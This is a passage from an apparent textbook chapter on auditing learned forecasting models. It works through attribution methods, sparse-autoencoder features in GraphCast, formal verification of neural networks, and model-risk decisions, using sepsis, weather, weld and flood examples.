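Saliency is the slope of the forecast with respect to each input. Unlike the gradient of the forecast error, it doesn't depend on what actually happened. The patient to whom the small sepsis network gives an 18% forecast has a heart rate 1 standard deviation above average and a temperature 2 standard deviations above. The saliency, measured on the log-odds of sepsis, is 1.62 for heart rate and 0.12 for temperature. These slopes describe the effect of small changes from the patient's present values, so they don't explain why the forecast is 18% when the network gives an average patient 12%.

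Integrated gradients can explain a difference like that. The user picks a baseline x′, here the average patient, and adds up the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + s(x − x′))/∂xᵢ ds

On the first 16.7% of this line, both units between the inputs and the output are at zero, so neither input affects the output. On the next 38.9%, only the unit with the negative outgoing weight is active, and the gradients are 0.42 for heart rate and −0.63 for temperature. On the last 44.4%, both units are active, and the gradients are 1.62 for heart rate and 0.12 for temperature.

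- Heart rate: 1 × (0.389 × 0.42 + 0.444 × 1.62) = 0.88
- Temperature: 2 × (0.389 × −0.63 + 0.444 × 0.12) = −0.38

The scores add up to 0.5, which is the difference between this patient's log-odds (−1.5) and the average patient's (−2.0).

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the same difference without using gradients. They switch the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, in every possible order, and average the change that each input makes. With n inputs, the score of input i is:

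φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

The sum covers every group S of the other inputs, and f(S) is the output when only the inputs in S have their actual values.

Suppose another model forecasts sepsis from low blood pressure (A) and confusion (B). It gives a probability of 0.1 with neither, 0.3 with A alone, 0.2 with B alone and 0.9 with both. If A is considered first, it adds 0.2 and B then adds 0.6. If B is considered first, it adds 0.1 and A then adds 0.7. Averaging over the two orders gives A (0.2 + 0.7)/2 = 0.45 and B (0.6 + 0.1)/2 = 0.35, which together account for the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

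For the patient with the 18% forecast, the three methods give these scores:

| Method | Heart rate | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1.62 | 0.12 |
| Integrated gradients, from an average patient | 0.88 | −0.38 |
| Shapley values, from an average patient | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Either of the last two, from a patient with the same heart rate and an average temperature | 0 | 0.50 |

Every row is calculated correctly for the same network and the same patient, but temperature has a positive score in two rows and a negative score in the others. A doctor who saw only one row could conclude that the fever had raised the forecast or lowered it, depending on the row.

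The computation needed for exact Shapley values grows quickly with the number of inputs. Even 20 inputs have about a million combinations, so most software approximates the values. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) notes that an efficient exact method exists for decision trees. This makes Shapley values practical for tree-based models like version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere.

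Some combinations of a patient's values with baseline values may be impossible. For example, if a patient's blood pressure is 75 over 45 and the baseline is 120 over 80, one combination is 75 over 80, which no person can have. The model was never trained on such a reading, but its output still counts towards the scores.

### Dividing the output does not divide the error

Suppose hospital records show that 40% of patients with both low blood pressure and confusion develop sepsis, and that the model's other three probabilities are right. Its forecast of 0.9 is then 0.5 too high. Alone, A adds 0.2 and B adds 0.1, so if the model simply added these effects, it would correctly forecast 0.4 for patients with both. The whole error comes from the extra 0.5 that the model adds for the combination. Shapley values split that 0.5 equally between A and B, so they don't show that the error comes from the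 combination. An auditor who blamed A because it has the larger Shapley value, and set it to its baseline, would get a forecast of 0.2 for these patients, which is too low.

The scores also depend on the baseline. On a ward where every patient has low blood pressure, the natural baseline is a patient with A alone. For the same forecast of 0.9, B then scores 0.6 and A scores zero.

Higgs and colleagues describe a case in which Mamalakis and colleagues trained a network to compute the global average temperature from a map of the year's temperatures. The tropics and subtropics received high scores when the baseline was 0°C everywhere, whereas land and the mid-latitude oceans did when the baseline was the average for 1850–1880. Each map of scores is reasonable for its own purpose, but someone looking for a fault could study a different part of the world depending on the baseline.

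### Do the scores depend on the model at all?

A saliency map, which is meant to highlight the parts of an image that matter to a classifier, can look convincing for reasons unrelated to the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) points out that an edge detector produces similar-looking maps without using the model or its training data. The paper proposes two tests. One compares a trained network's maps with those from the same network design with random weights. The other compares them with maps from a network that was trained on shuffled labels and so can't have learned anything useful about the original task. If the maps hardly change, they don't explain what the network learned.

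Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanation maps change when a model's weights or training labels are randomised. Only two of the methods fully passed, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023). For an image of a handwritten zero, most methods produced very similar maps whether the model had been trained on correct or random labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) names guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as methods whose maps did not depend on the model's parameters or its training data. Plain gradients changed a great deal when the researchers randomised the weights. But when they multiplied the gradient by the image, the outline of a bird stayed visible throughout, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). This is probably because the product contains the image itself.

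These results depend partly on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object and passed the modified tests. A method that fails the original tests may therefore still be useful on other tasks. Passing is only weak evidence that a method works, since any sensible explanation should change when the model does.

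*Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo et al., 2022) describes a test closer to an auditor's work. The researchers trained image classifiers to rely on a planted false clue, then examined whether explanations would reveal it to someone who did not know what to look for. The explanations were ineffective, especially when the clue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also sometimes pointed to a false clue that the model did not use. The doctors who questioned the pneumonia models had an advantage because they already knew that asthma was dangerous.

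### A system with known equations

Nobody knows the correct scores for an image classifier, so those tests can expose a bad method but can't confirm a good one. Higgs and colleagues got around this by using the Lorenz-63 system, a standard example of chaos with three variables:

- dx/dt = 10(y − x)
- dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y
- dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

A small neural network learned to forecast the three variables 0.25 time units ahead almost perfectly (R² = 0.9999). The true gradient, which describes how the future state depends on each variable, was calculated from the equations. Putting this gradient into the formulas of the explanation methods gave three reference answers that did not depend on the network.

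| Reference answer | Methods that agreed with it |
|---|---|
| True gradient | Saliency |
| True gradient times the input | Input times gradient, and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation |
| True gradient integrated from the average state | Integrated gradients and Shapley values |

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output back through the network, dividing it at each layer according to how much each unit contributed. A third version, which discards negative contributions, agreed less well with the others in its group. Discarding them helps when someone wants evidence for a label such as "cat" but distorts a forecast that results from opposing influences.

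When Higgs and colleagues compared attribution methods with their own reference, the direction of influence agreed in 90–100% of cases and the sizes correlated at 0.86–0.99, leaving out that third version. Against a reference for a different group, the figures fell to 65–76% and 0.19–0.33. Two methods that give different results for a forecast may therefore both be working properly but calculating different quantities. Accepting the result most methods share would not show which method had found a fault.

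The network could also differ from the equations because it had learned the wrong dependence on its inputs. The explanations tended to differ most from their references in the stable parts of the system, where the forecasts were most accurate. Small errors grow slowly there, so a network can respond wrongly to its inputs and still forecast well. In the unstable part, it has to get the main response right. The link between this disagreement and forecast accuracy was weak (a rank correlation of 0.23), and part of the pattern may be geometric, since agreement is easier to reach where one direction dominates the response. Even so, accurate forecasts did not guarantee that the network had learned the right dependence.

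Researchers have no exact reference for the real atmosphere, but they can compare a learned model's gradients with those of a physics model. Higgs and colleagues report two such comparisons with different results. For cyclone Xynthia, a neural network and a physics model both traced the storm's strengthening to the same narrow band of moisture. For GraphCast, Tian and colleagues found a false sensitivity where they disturbed the atmosphere, no sign of the expected pattern upstream, and a sensitivity to moisture about ten times too large. GraphCast's gradients were numerically exact, so the model had probably learned something unphysical. An auditor would still have to find out which forecasts this affects.

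### Features inside the network

GraphCast represents the atmosphere internally with 512 numbers at each of 40,962 points on a mesh, and it updates them in 16 layers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites these numbers as a sum of a few learned patterns, or features:

v ≈ b + α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + …

Here v is the list of 512 numbers at one point, b is a constant list, each w is a feature, and its activation α is how strongly that feature is present. Training adjusts the features to reproduce v closely while keeping nearly all the activations at zero.

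For example, suppose v has only two numbers, (3, 4), and the features are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could write v as 3 times the first feature plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third alone. Its training favors the second option because it uses fewer features. If (0.6, 0.8) is active mainly where there are storms, it is a candidate for a storm feature.

MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained sparse autoencoders on GraphCast's eighth layer, using four decades of ERA5 weather data. The one they studied most had 4,096 features, of which at most 32 could be active at any point. They trained it without labels for weather systems, then compared each feature with crowdsourced maps of tropical cyclones from 2019 to 2021.

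They scored the match with F1, which combines precision with the share of cyclone points that the feature caught:

F1 = 2 × precision × share caught / (precision + share caught)

The best feature, number 3243, scored 0.48. A feature that caught 48% of the cyclone points and was right 48% of the times it activated would get that score. The best of GraphCast's 512 numbers scored only 0.01. The autoencoder calculates its features from those same numbers, so the cyclone information must have been spread across many of them.

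The method worked less well for other weather. For atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air, a single internal number scored 0.30, better than one of the autoencoders. No feature scored above 0.1 for atmospheric blocking, in which a weather pattern stalls. Blocking often causes heatwaves, so this is a serious gap for anyone investigating forecasts of record heat.

MacMillan and Ouellette also trained an autoencoder on a version of GraphCast with random weights. Its features followed daily and seasonal cycles too, because the weather data do. A feature that follows the seasons is therefore not evidence that GraphCast learned about them. Judged by eye, the trained network's features looked much more like weather patterns, while the random network's were mostly tied to particular regions.

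#### Training the autoencoder again

In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same features appear each time an autoencoder is trained. They trained autoencoders with five random seeds for each of GraphCast's 16 layers and compared the features with 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019, later than GraphCast's training data.

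In the eighth layer, the leading cyclone feature had a median F1 between 0.345 and 0.512, depending on the seed, and its lead over the next feature ranged from 0.027 to 0.308. With one seed, different features best matched the cyclones' positions and their pressure patterns. A name like "feature 3243" therefore applies only to one training run and can't serve as a permanent label for a part of GraphCast. A broader pattern did recur, with several features sharing the information about a cyclone's position and a smaller group also reflecting its pressure.

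Even a leading feature can miss a storm in its early or late stages. During Hurricane Dorian in 2019, one such feature was weak and patchy while the storm was forming, reached an F1 of 0.85 at the storm's height, and faded before the storm ended. An auditor who found no activation for a developing cyclone therefore could not conclude that GraphCast had failed to detect it.

Liu and colleagues changed only the autoencoder's random seed and studied one trained copy of GraphCast. Retraining GraphCast itself could change the features more, since networks that differ only in their seed can behave differently on unfamiliar cases.

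The type of autoencoder also affects which features are found. In *Beyond Linear Superposition*, Cheon (2026) applied a standard autoencoder and a more flexible one to another learned weather model, SONNY. Both had a feature within 3° of Typhoon Mangkhut in 2018. For the European heatwave of June 2019, the flexible version had a feature within 2° of the centre, while the standard version's closest match was 51° away, over the Middle East. Someone using only the standard version might have concluded that SONNY did not represent the heatwave internally.

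Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, avoid choosing features. They convert the internal state after each layer into the form that the model's final stage takes as input, and so obtain a weather map for every layer. In GraphCast and two other models, the early layers mostly changed large weather patterns and the later ones smaller patterns. An auditor could use these maps to find the layer at which a bad forecast departs from a good one. That layer need not contain the fault, because it may be responding correctly to faulty input.

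### From correlation to intervention

Liu and colleagues say that their results show a correspondence between features and cyclones, and that only intervening on those features could show whether GraphCast uses them. A feature might track storms closely without affecting the forecast.

MacMillan and Ouellette altered GraphCast's ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida (2021) by multiplying the activation of feature 3243 by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5 at every six-hour step. The higher the factor, the stronger the hurricane, while its path stayed roughly the same. At 1.5 the storm grew out of control, but after smaller changes the winds still matched the pressure pattern as physics requires. Other cyclones they tested responded similarly. The feature therefore influences the strength of forecast storms, but the experiment did not test whether it causes any of GraphCast's errors.

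Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, examined GraphCast's known tendency to make rapidly strengthening cyclones too weak. They chose one feature associated with convection (rising moist air) and one associated with spin in the lower atmosphere, and reduced each to its usual storm-free level in forecasts of seven cyclones. In the median storm, central pressure then fell by 2.5 and 3.0 hPa less, respectively. Doing the same to control features made a difference of less than 0.1 hPa. However, the controls were matched only on how often they were active worldwide. Inside the storms they reached about 2% of the level of the convection features, so there was little to remove.

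Gu and Last then amplified the features. With the best setting for each storm, the median reduction in the pressure error was 51% for convection and 42% for spin. But finding the best setting requires knowing how the storm turned out. In a fairer test, they chose the setting for each storm from the other six:

| Correction | Median pressure error |
|---|---|
| None | 6.4–6.5 hPa |
| Amplify the convection feature | 7.4 hPa |
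| Amplify the spin feature | 2.5 hPa |
| Add the average error of the other six storms | 2.3 hPa |

The convection feature no longer helped. For Typhoon Haishen, amplifying it raised the error from 4.9 to 12.9 hPa. The spin feature still helped, but slightly less than a simple correction to the reported pressure that doesn't use the network's internals.

All seven storms had strengthened rapidly, so the forecaster's dilemma applies again, because almost any change that strengthens cyclones will look good on storms that became strong. To find out whether amplifying the spin feature is a useful correction, Gu and Last would also need to test it on storms that stayed weak, where it might create false alarms. They also measured errors against ERA5, in which these storms are more than 40 hPa weaker than in the best measurements.

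A successful correction also does not show that the spin feature caused the error. Vonich and Hakim removed most of the error from GraphCast's ten-day forecasts by changing only the initial conditions, but much of that change probably compensated for faults in the model. GraphCast's storms may be too weak because training on squared error favours less extreme forecasts. If so, the training objective causes the error, and adjusting the spin feature only compensates for it.

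#### Features without a physical meaning

An auditor who examines only the features that a meteorologist can name may miss others that affect the forecast. Gu and Last found a feature that stays at fixed points on GraphCast's mesh regardless of the weather. Removing it increased the error in two-day forecasts of 500 hPa height by 19%, while removing a feature that covered a similar area made almost no difference. MacMillan and Ouellette had noticed such features earlier and called them spurious, but GraphCast's forecasts evidently depend on at least one of them.

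Hu, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry*, which studies a version of Microsoft's Aurora that forecasts air pollution. They found features that controlled the chemical forecast but did not correspond neatly to single atmospheric processes. They learned more about the model's faults from its outputs, which contained chemically inconsistent mixtures of gases and showed wildfire smoke fading towards normal levels. A plausible cause of the smoke error lies outside the learned function, in the model's inputs, which include the pollution already in the air when the forecast starts but no information about fires that are still burning.

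### What it takes to locate an error

An explanation gives the auditor a hypothesis about where the fault is. Before accepting it, the auditor needs to confirm that the hypothesis makes correct predictions about new cases, that an intervention based on it removes the error, and that the repair does no harm elsewhere.

Suppose an auditor of the small sepsis network notices temperature's negative Shapley value and suspects the unit with the negative outgoing weight. When only that unit is active, a higher temperature lowers the forecast. The auditor predicts that forecasts will be too low for feverish patients with a slow heart rate and about right for feverish patients with a fast heart rate. The hospital then collects data on 200 new patients from the slow group, with forecasts of about 3%. If the forecasts were right, about 6 should develop sepsis, with a standard deviation of 2.4. If 24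 do, and the forecasts for the fast group are about right, the auditor's prediction has succeeded. This would be much weaker evidence if the auditor had chosen the slow group after seeing the outcomes.

Next, the auditor switches the unit off and changes nothing else. For a patient whose heart rate is one standard deviation below average and whose temperature is two above, the forecast rises from 2.8% to 12%, which matches the 24 cases in 200. The auditor should also try a change of similar size to another part of the network that is active for the same patients. If that corrects the forecast equally well, the experiment hasn't shown that the error comes from this unit in particular.

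Switching off the unit also raises the forecast for the original patient, who has a fast heart rate, from 18% to 31%. If 18% was right for patients like that, the unit was causing wrong forecasts for some patients and helping to produce correct ones for others, so deleting it would only move the error from one group to another. It might be better to retrain the network with a rule that a higher temperature can never lower the forecast. The auditor would then test the retrained network on new patients, both from these two groups and from outside them, and check that it does better than a simple adjustment to the old network's output.

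The cyclone studies meet this standard to different degrees:

| Study | Tested on new cases | Intervention | Repair without harm elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, GraphCast | Yes, but for a match with cyclones, not for errors | None | None |
| MacMillan and Ouellette, GraphCast | Yes, but for a match with cyclones, not for errors | Changed the strength of storms | None |
| Gu and Last, GraphCast | Settings chosen from other storms | Changed the strength of storms and, for spin, reduced the error | Not tested on storms that stayed weak |
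| Sun and colleagues, FourCastNet | Yes, on storms after the training period | Removed strong cyclones from the training data | Including them improved the strongest storms and left ordinary scores unchanged |

The FourCastNet experiment comes closest to locating an error. It did not involve examining the network's internals, but it required retraining the network many times. Attribution and internal features take far less computation to examine, so their best use at present may be to help an auditor choose which retraining experiment to run.

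## What can be proved before use, and how to decide

A model that passes its tests may still fail on a case nobody tried. Formal verification covers infinitely many cases at once. A program called a verifier takes a trained network, a region of possible inputs and a statement about the output. It tries either to prove that the statement holds everywhere in the region or to find a counterexample, an input for which the statement is false. A proof can rule out some errors before anyone uses the model, but it cannot establish that the forecasts are right, so someone still has to decide whether the remaining errors are acceptable.

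### Bounding a network's output

Here is a network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

ReLU(z) is max(0, z), as in the sepsis network. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1. A million random tests would find no output above 1 but would leave most of the region untested.

The simplest method tracks the possible range of each quantity through the network. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so each ReLU output lies between 0 and 1, and the sum is at most 2. That bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it allows both units to equal 1 at once. One unit equals 1 only when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and the other only when those values are swapped.

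The verifier can then split the region. Where x₁ is at least x₂, the second unit is zero and the first is at most 1. Where x₂ is larger, the first is zero and the second is at most 1. The output therefore never exceeds 1. Halving the range of each input also works, because the simple bounds give at most 1 in each of the four resulting squares. Verifiers repeat this splitting and bounding, called branch and bound, until every piece has a tight enough bound or time runs out.

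Better bounds need less splitting. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Adding the lines for the two units gives:

(x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, which proves the property without splitting. Unlike the simple ranges, the lines include how the two units depend on the same inputs.

#### A proof about one patient

The sepsis network gives a forecast of 18% for a patient whose heart rate is 1 standard deviation above average and whose temperature is 2 standard deviations above. Suppose the alarm threshold is 15% and each measurement may be wrong by up to 0.1 standard deviations. The hospital wants to know whether errors within that range could prevent the alarm from sounding.

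Simple ranges put unit A between 0.67 and 0.93 and unit B between 0.85 and 1.15. The log-odds then lie between −1.8 and −1.2, and the forecast between 14% and 23%, which is too wide to settle whether measurement error could silence the alarm. But both units stay above zero throughout the region, so the log-odds change linearly, by 1.62 per unit of heart rate and 0.12 per unit of temperature. If each input is off by at most 0.1, the log-odds can move by at most 0.1 × (1.62 + 0.12) = 0.174. The forecast therefore stays between 15.8% and 21.0%, and errors of that size cannot silence the alarm.

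This calculation does not use the patient's outcome. If 40% of such patients develop sepsis, the forecast is far too low even though the proof is valid.

### The collision-avoidance networks

The best-known early success is *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which examined 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLU units. The inputs describe the speed and course of the aircraft and of a nearby intruder. The output is an advisory, either a turn or "clear of conflict".

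Each unit's output is either zero or positive, so 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Earlier specialised tools could handle only a single layer of 10 to 20 units.

Their program, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving sets of linear equations and inequalities. It looks for a counterexample by temporarily letting some units break the ReLU rule and then correcting them one by one. It handles a unit's two states separately only when these corrections fail, so it can ignore many units. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that certain networks always advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and never do so when it is close and on a collision course.

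Verifiers have since become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the original ACAS Xu checks took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 questions about these networks within a limit of about two minutes per question. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

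A counterexample gives an auditor an exact input on which the network breaks a rule. Engineers can run the network on that input to confirm the fault, then search nearby inputs to see how far it extends. They still don't know whether the data, the objective or something else in training caused the fault.

### What verifiers can handle now

The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. It combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound. Its results on individual tasks varied widely:

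| Task | Parameters | Property | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | Stability, monotonic response, expected range | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Settings for a power grid | 4,000–680,000 | Physical limits | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | Stability | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Stability | 123 | 0 | 77 |
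| Image classifiers, including cases chosen to be hard | not given | Stability | 27 | 11 | 22 |

The tool proved every property of the largest network but failed on more than a third of the questions about networks about 2,000 times smaller, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. If the input region is small, most ReLU units may stay on one side of zero throughout it, as both did for the sepsis patient, and the verifier then has few units to split. Transformers are harder to verify because their attention operation multiplies values that all depend on the input, and straight lines bound such products less tightly.

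The competition included no global weather model. Pangu-Weather is also built from transformers, and each of its four networks has about 64 million parameters, over 800 times as many as the small ones in the table. A ten-day GraphCast forecast also requires running the network forty times, and any looseness in the bounds after one step widens the region of inputs the verifier must consider at the next. Short forecasts over small regions are a more realistic target for now.

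Training can make a network easier to verify, but making it stable over a wide region of inputs reduces its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained to withstand small changes to every pixel. One network, trained for changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range, classified 84% of test images correctly, and a verifier could prove the answer correct and stable under such changes for 66%. For a network of the same design trained for changes four times as large, the figures were 57% and 35%.

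#### Can an auditor trust the verifier?

A verifier is a program and may have bugs. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claimed proof is much harder to check. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for the winner. They recorded none for the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool.

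On the vision transformers in the table, for example, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, while no other tool reported more than 123. ACT, which came tenth overall, may have a better method for these networks. But the task's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so false proofs could easily have gone unnoticed, and ACT gave ten incorrect results on other tasks. An auditor should want a second tool to confirm such a proof. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

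Rounding creates a smaller gap. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers, and different machines may round differently. If a forecast can come very close to the 15% threshold, the alarm may sound on one machine and not on another. The hospital can allow for this by proving that the forecast stays above 15.1%.

### Properties worth proving about a forecast

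The task on remaining life comes closest to a risk forecast. Its networks, from Collins Aerospace, estimate how long an aircraft component will last from a series of sensor readings. Seven tools settled all 62 questions. The properties checked there and for the power grid have counterparts in medicine and weather:

- Physical limits: a rainfall forecast should never be negative. In the power-grid task, the networks propose settings for generators and lines, and the verifier checks that the worst violation of limits on power flow and voltage stays within a tolerance.
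- Monotonic response: more rain upstream should never lower a flood forecast, and more wear should never lengthen a component's predicted life.
- Stability: small measurement errors should not change the forecast by more than a stated amount. The aircraft task varied between 2 and 16 readings by 5% to 40%.
- Expected range: if certain inputs lie within given limits, the forecast should too. For example, an engineer might require a short predicted life whenever vibration and temperature are both very high.

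A verifier could have shown whether the pneumonia networks had learned the asthma error by checking a monotonic property, that adding asthma to a patient's record never lowers the predicted risk. It would not have found the feared problem with pregnant women unless someone had also thought to specify a property for pregnancy, just as checking a fault tree does not reveal a failure that the tree leaves out.

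The property itself can also be wrong. Some patients with sepsis are abnormally cold, and for a patient at 35°C, warming towards normal may be a good sign. The hospital should therefore require that "a higher temperature never lowers the risk of sepsis" only above normal temperature. A counterexample below normal would not be evidence of a fault.

Stability is not always desirable. The atmosphere roughly doubles small errors every day, which would multiply them about a thousandfold in ten days if nothing limited their growth. A ten-day forecast that barely changed when its initial conditions did would therefore misrepresent the weather. Developers can sensibly require stability in forecasts a few hours ahead, or in a hospital score that should not jump when a thermometer is slightly off.

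Some properties don't need a verifier because developers can build them in. The logistic function keeps every output between 0 and 1 whatever the weights are, and software for boosted trees can force the score to rise with a chosen input.

#### Why a proof does not make a forecast true

A constant flood forecast of 7.5% fully satisfies the first three kinds of property because it never changes, but it doesn't help anyone decide when to evacuate.

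All these properties relate the network's inputs to its outputs, but whether a forecast is true depends on whether the river floods. To prove that every forecast was right, an engineer would need a formula that gave the correct flood risk for every input, and could then use that formula instead of the network. Such a formula would be a complete specification, and Delseny and colleagues list the difficulty of writing one among the main obstacles to certifying learned systems.

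Proofs are most useful for ruling out outputs that would be wrong under any circumstances, such as negative rainfall. Errors of calibration and discrimination have to be measured by comparing forecasts with outcomes.

#### Estimating what a proof leaves out

For some tasks, engineers use statistics to estimate the error rate that remains. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) do this in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* for cameras that detect obstacles ahead of driverless freight trains. They divide the possible images into groups that the trained network processes in a similar way, then test across the groups to obtain an upper limit on the chance of a dangerous misclassification. That limit goes into a conventional risk calculation for the whole train. Engineers can certify the train's other safety controls by existing methods.

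They calculate that a design with three detection units could keep dangerous failures below one in ten million hours at speeds up to 120 km/h. The train uses the units' output only when all three agree, and otherwise falls back to a safe state. But the calculation assumes that the units fail independently, which was the mistake in the pumping station's fault tree. This assumption needs its own evidence, because fog could blind all three units at once, and detectors trained on the same images could easily make the same errors.

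### Model risk

A model can be far from perfect and still be worth using if the existing practice is worse. Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, define model risk as the expected harm from a model's wrong or misused outputs, with any benefits counted as negative harm. For a limited list of situations s and outputs o, it is:

R = Σ_s Σ_o P(s) × P(o | s) × I(s, o)

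P(s) is the probability of situation s, P(o | s) is the probability that the model gives output o in that situation, and I(s, o) is the impact of acting on that output. A forecast that nobody acts on has no impact, so a hospital can safely run a new model in the background while collecting evidence.

#### An example with welds

Di Francesco and colleagues trained a network to sort X-ray images of welds into four classes: no anomaly, cracking, porosity (gas bubbles) and lack of penetration, where the weld is not deep enough. They tested it on 246 images and compared three ways of inspecting welds. A human inspector could check every image, the network could work alone, or the inspector could check only the images in which the network reported cracking or lack of penetration. These were the expected costs per image, including repairs and failures:

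| True state of the weld | Inspector | Network alone | Network, then inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anomaly | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The inspector is the cheapest option for every kind of damaged weld, and the combined method is the cheapest for sound ones, so the best choice overall depends on what share of the welds are sound. If the three kinds of damage are equally common, the combined method is the cheapest overall when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound. The same network could therefore be a good choice for some construction projects but not others.

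The cost in the last row looks high even though the network recognised all 60 test images with lack of penetration. The Bayesian calculation starts with one imaginary case in each of the four classes, which gives a 1 in 64 chance of passing such a weld as sound. With an average failure cost of about £97,500, this possibility alone adds some £1,500. The caution is reasonable, since 60 successes in a row are compatible with a miss rate of up to 5%, but the extra cost is due to the small number of tests.

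The comparison also assumes that inspectors never make mistakes. Di Francesco and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, but they chose it to hold the network to the hardest possible standard. With the costs they used, using an inspector who missed about 4% of cracked welds would be no cheaper on those welds than using the network alone.

#### When to stop testing

British safety regulation requires companies to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that the cost of reducing them further would be disproportionate to the benefit. Di Francesco and colleagues apply this standard to models by asking what further testing would be worth.

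A test has value in this sense only if its result could change the decision. For 100 images of welds with lack of penetration, they calculate that perfect knowledge of the network's reliability would be worth at most £5,107. If the tests cost more than that, they regard the model risk as ALARP. For sound welds, further testing is worth nothing, because no plausible result would make another method cheaper. The company should therefore spend its testing budget on cases where the choice between methods is close, which are not always those where the model's predictions are least certain.

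This stopping rule is less strict than the traditional legal test. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), an English court held that a company can reject a precaution as not reasonably practicable only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A company that followed the stopping rule and refused to spend £6,000 on tests worth £5,107 might therefore fail the legal test. The tests' value also depends on the prices that the company puts on failures, so someone other than the model's developers should check those prices. British rules already require banks to have their models independently validated. Regulators in Britain and the United States introduced rules on model risk after the 2008 financial crisis, in which banks had relied too heavily on complicated models.

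### When the location of the errors reverses the choice

Suppose a flood agency compares its old practice with a learned model on the same record. The agency assigns a loss of 100 to a miss and 5 to a false alarm.

| | Misses | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old practice | 10 | 20 | 10 × 100 + 20 × 5 = 1,100 |
| Learned model | 4 | 60 | 4 × 100 + 60 × 5 = 700 |

Although the model looks clearly better, suppose the agency then finds that all four floods it missed were higher than any before, while only one of the ten missed by the old practice was. Nobody had prepared for floods that high, and the agency puts the cost of missing one at 500.

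| | Ordinary misses | Unprecedented misses | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old practice | 9 × 100 | 1 × 500 | 20 × 5 | 1,500 |
| Learned model | 0 × 100 | 4 × 500 | 60 × 5 | 2,300 |

The old practice is now better, although neither system's forecasts have changed. The choice reverses once missing an unprecedented flood costs more than about 233. An agency could not have discovered this from the number of misses alone.

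Knowing where the errors lie also gives the agency a third option, which is to raise an alarm whenever either system does. The model caught every ordinary flood, and the old practice missed only one unprecedented flood, so the combination would miss at most one flood and have at most 80 false alarms. Its total cost would be no more than 900, which is lower than that of either system alone. The advantage could shrink in practice, because people who receive 80 false alarms may begin to ignore the real ones, which would raise the cost of each false alarm above 5.

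#### When nobody knows how often the worst case happens

The calculation above assumes that the future will contain as many unprecedented floods as the record did. Suppose there were five, so the model missed 80% of them and the old practice 20%. If a future period of the same length contains k such floods, and everything else stays the same, the expected costs are:

- Old practice: 1,000 + 100k
- Learned model: 300 + 400k

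The two are equal when k is about 2.3. Five past floods are weak evidence of how many to expect, especially in a changing climate, and they also leave the miss rates very uncertain.

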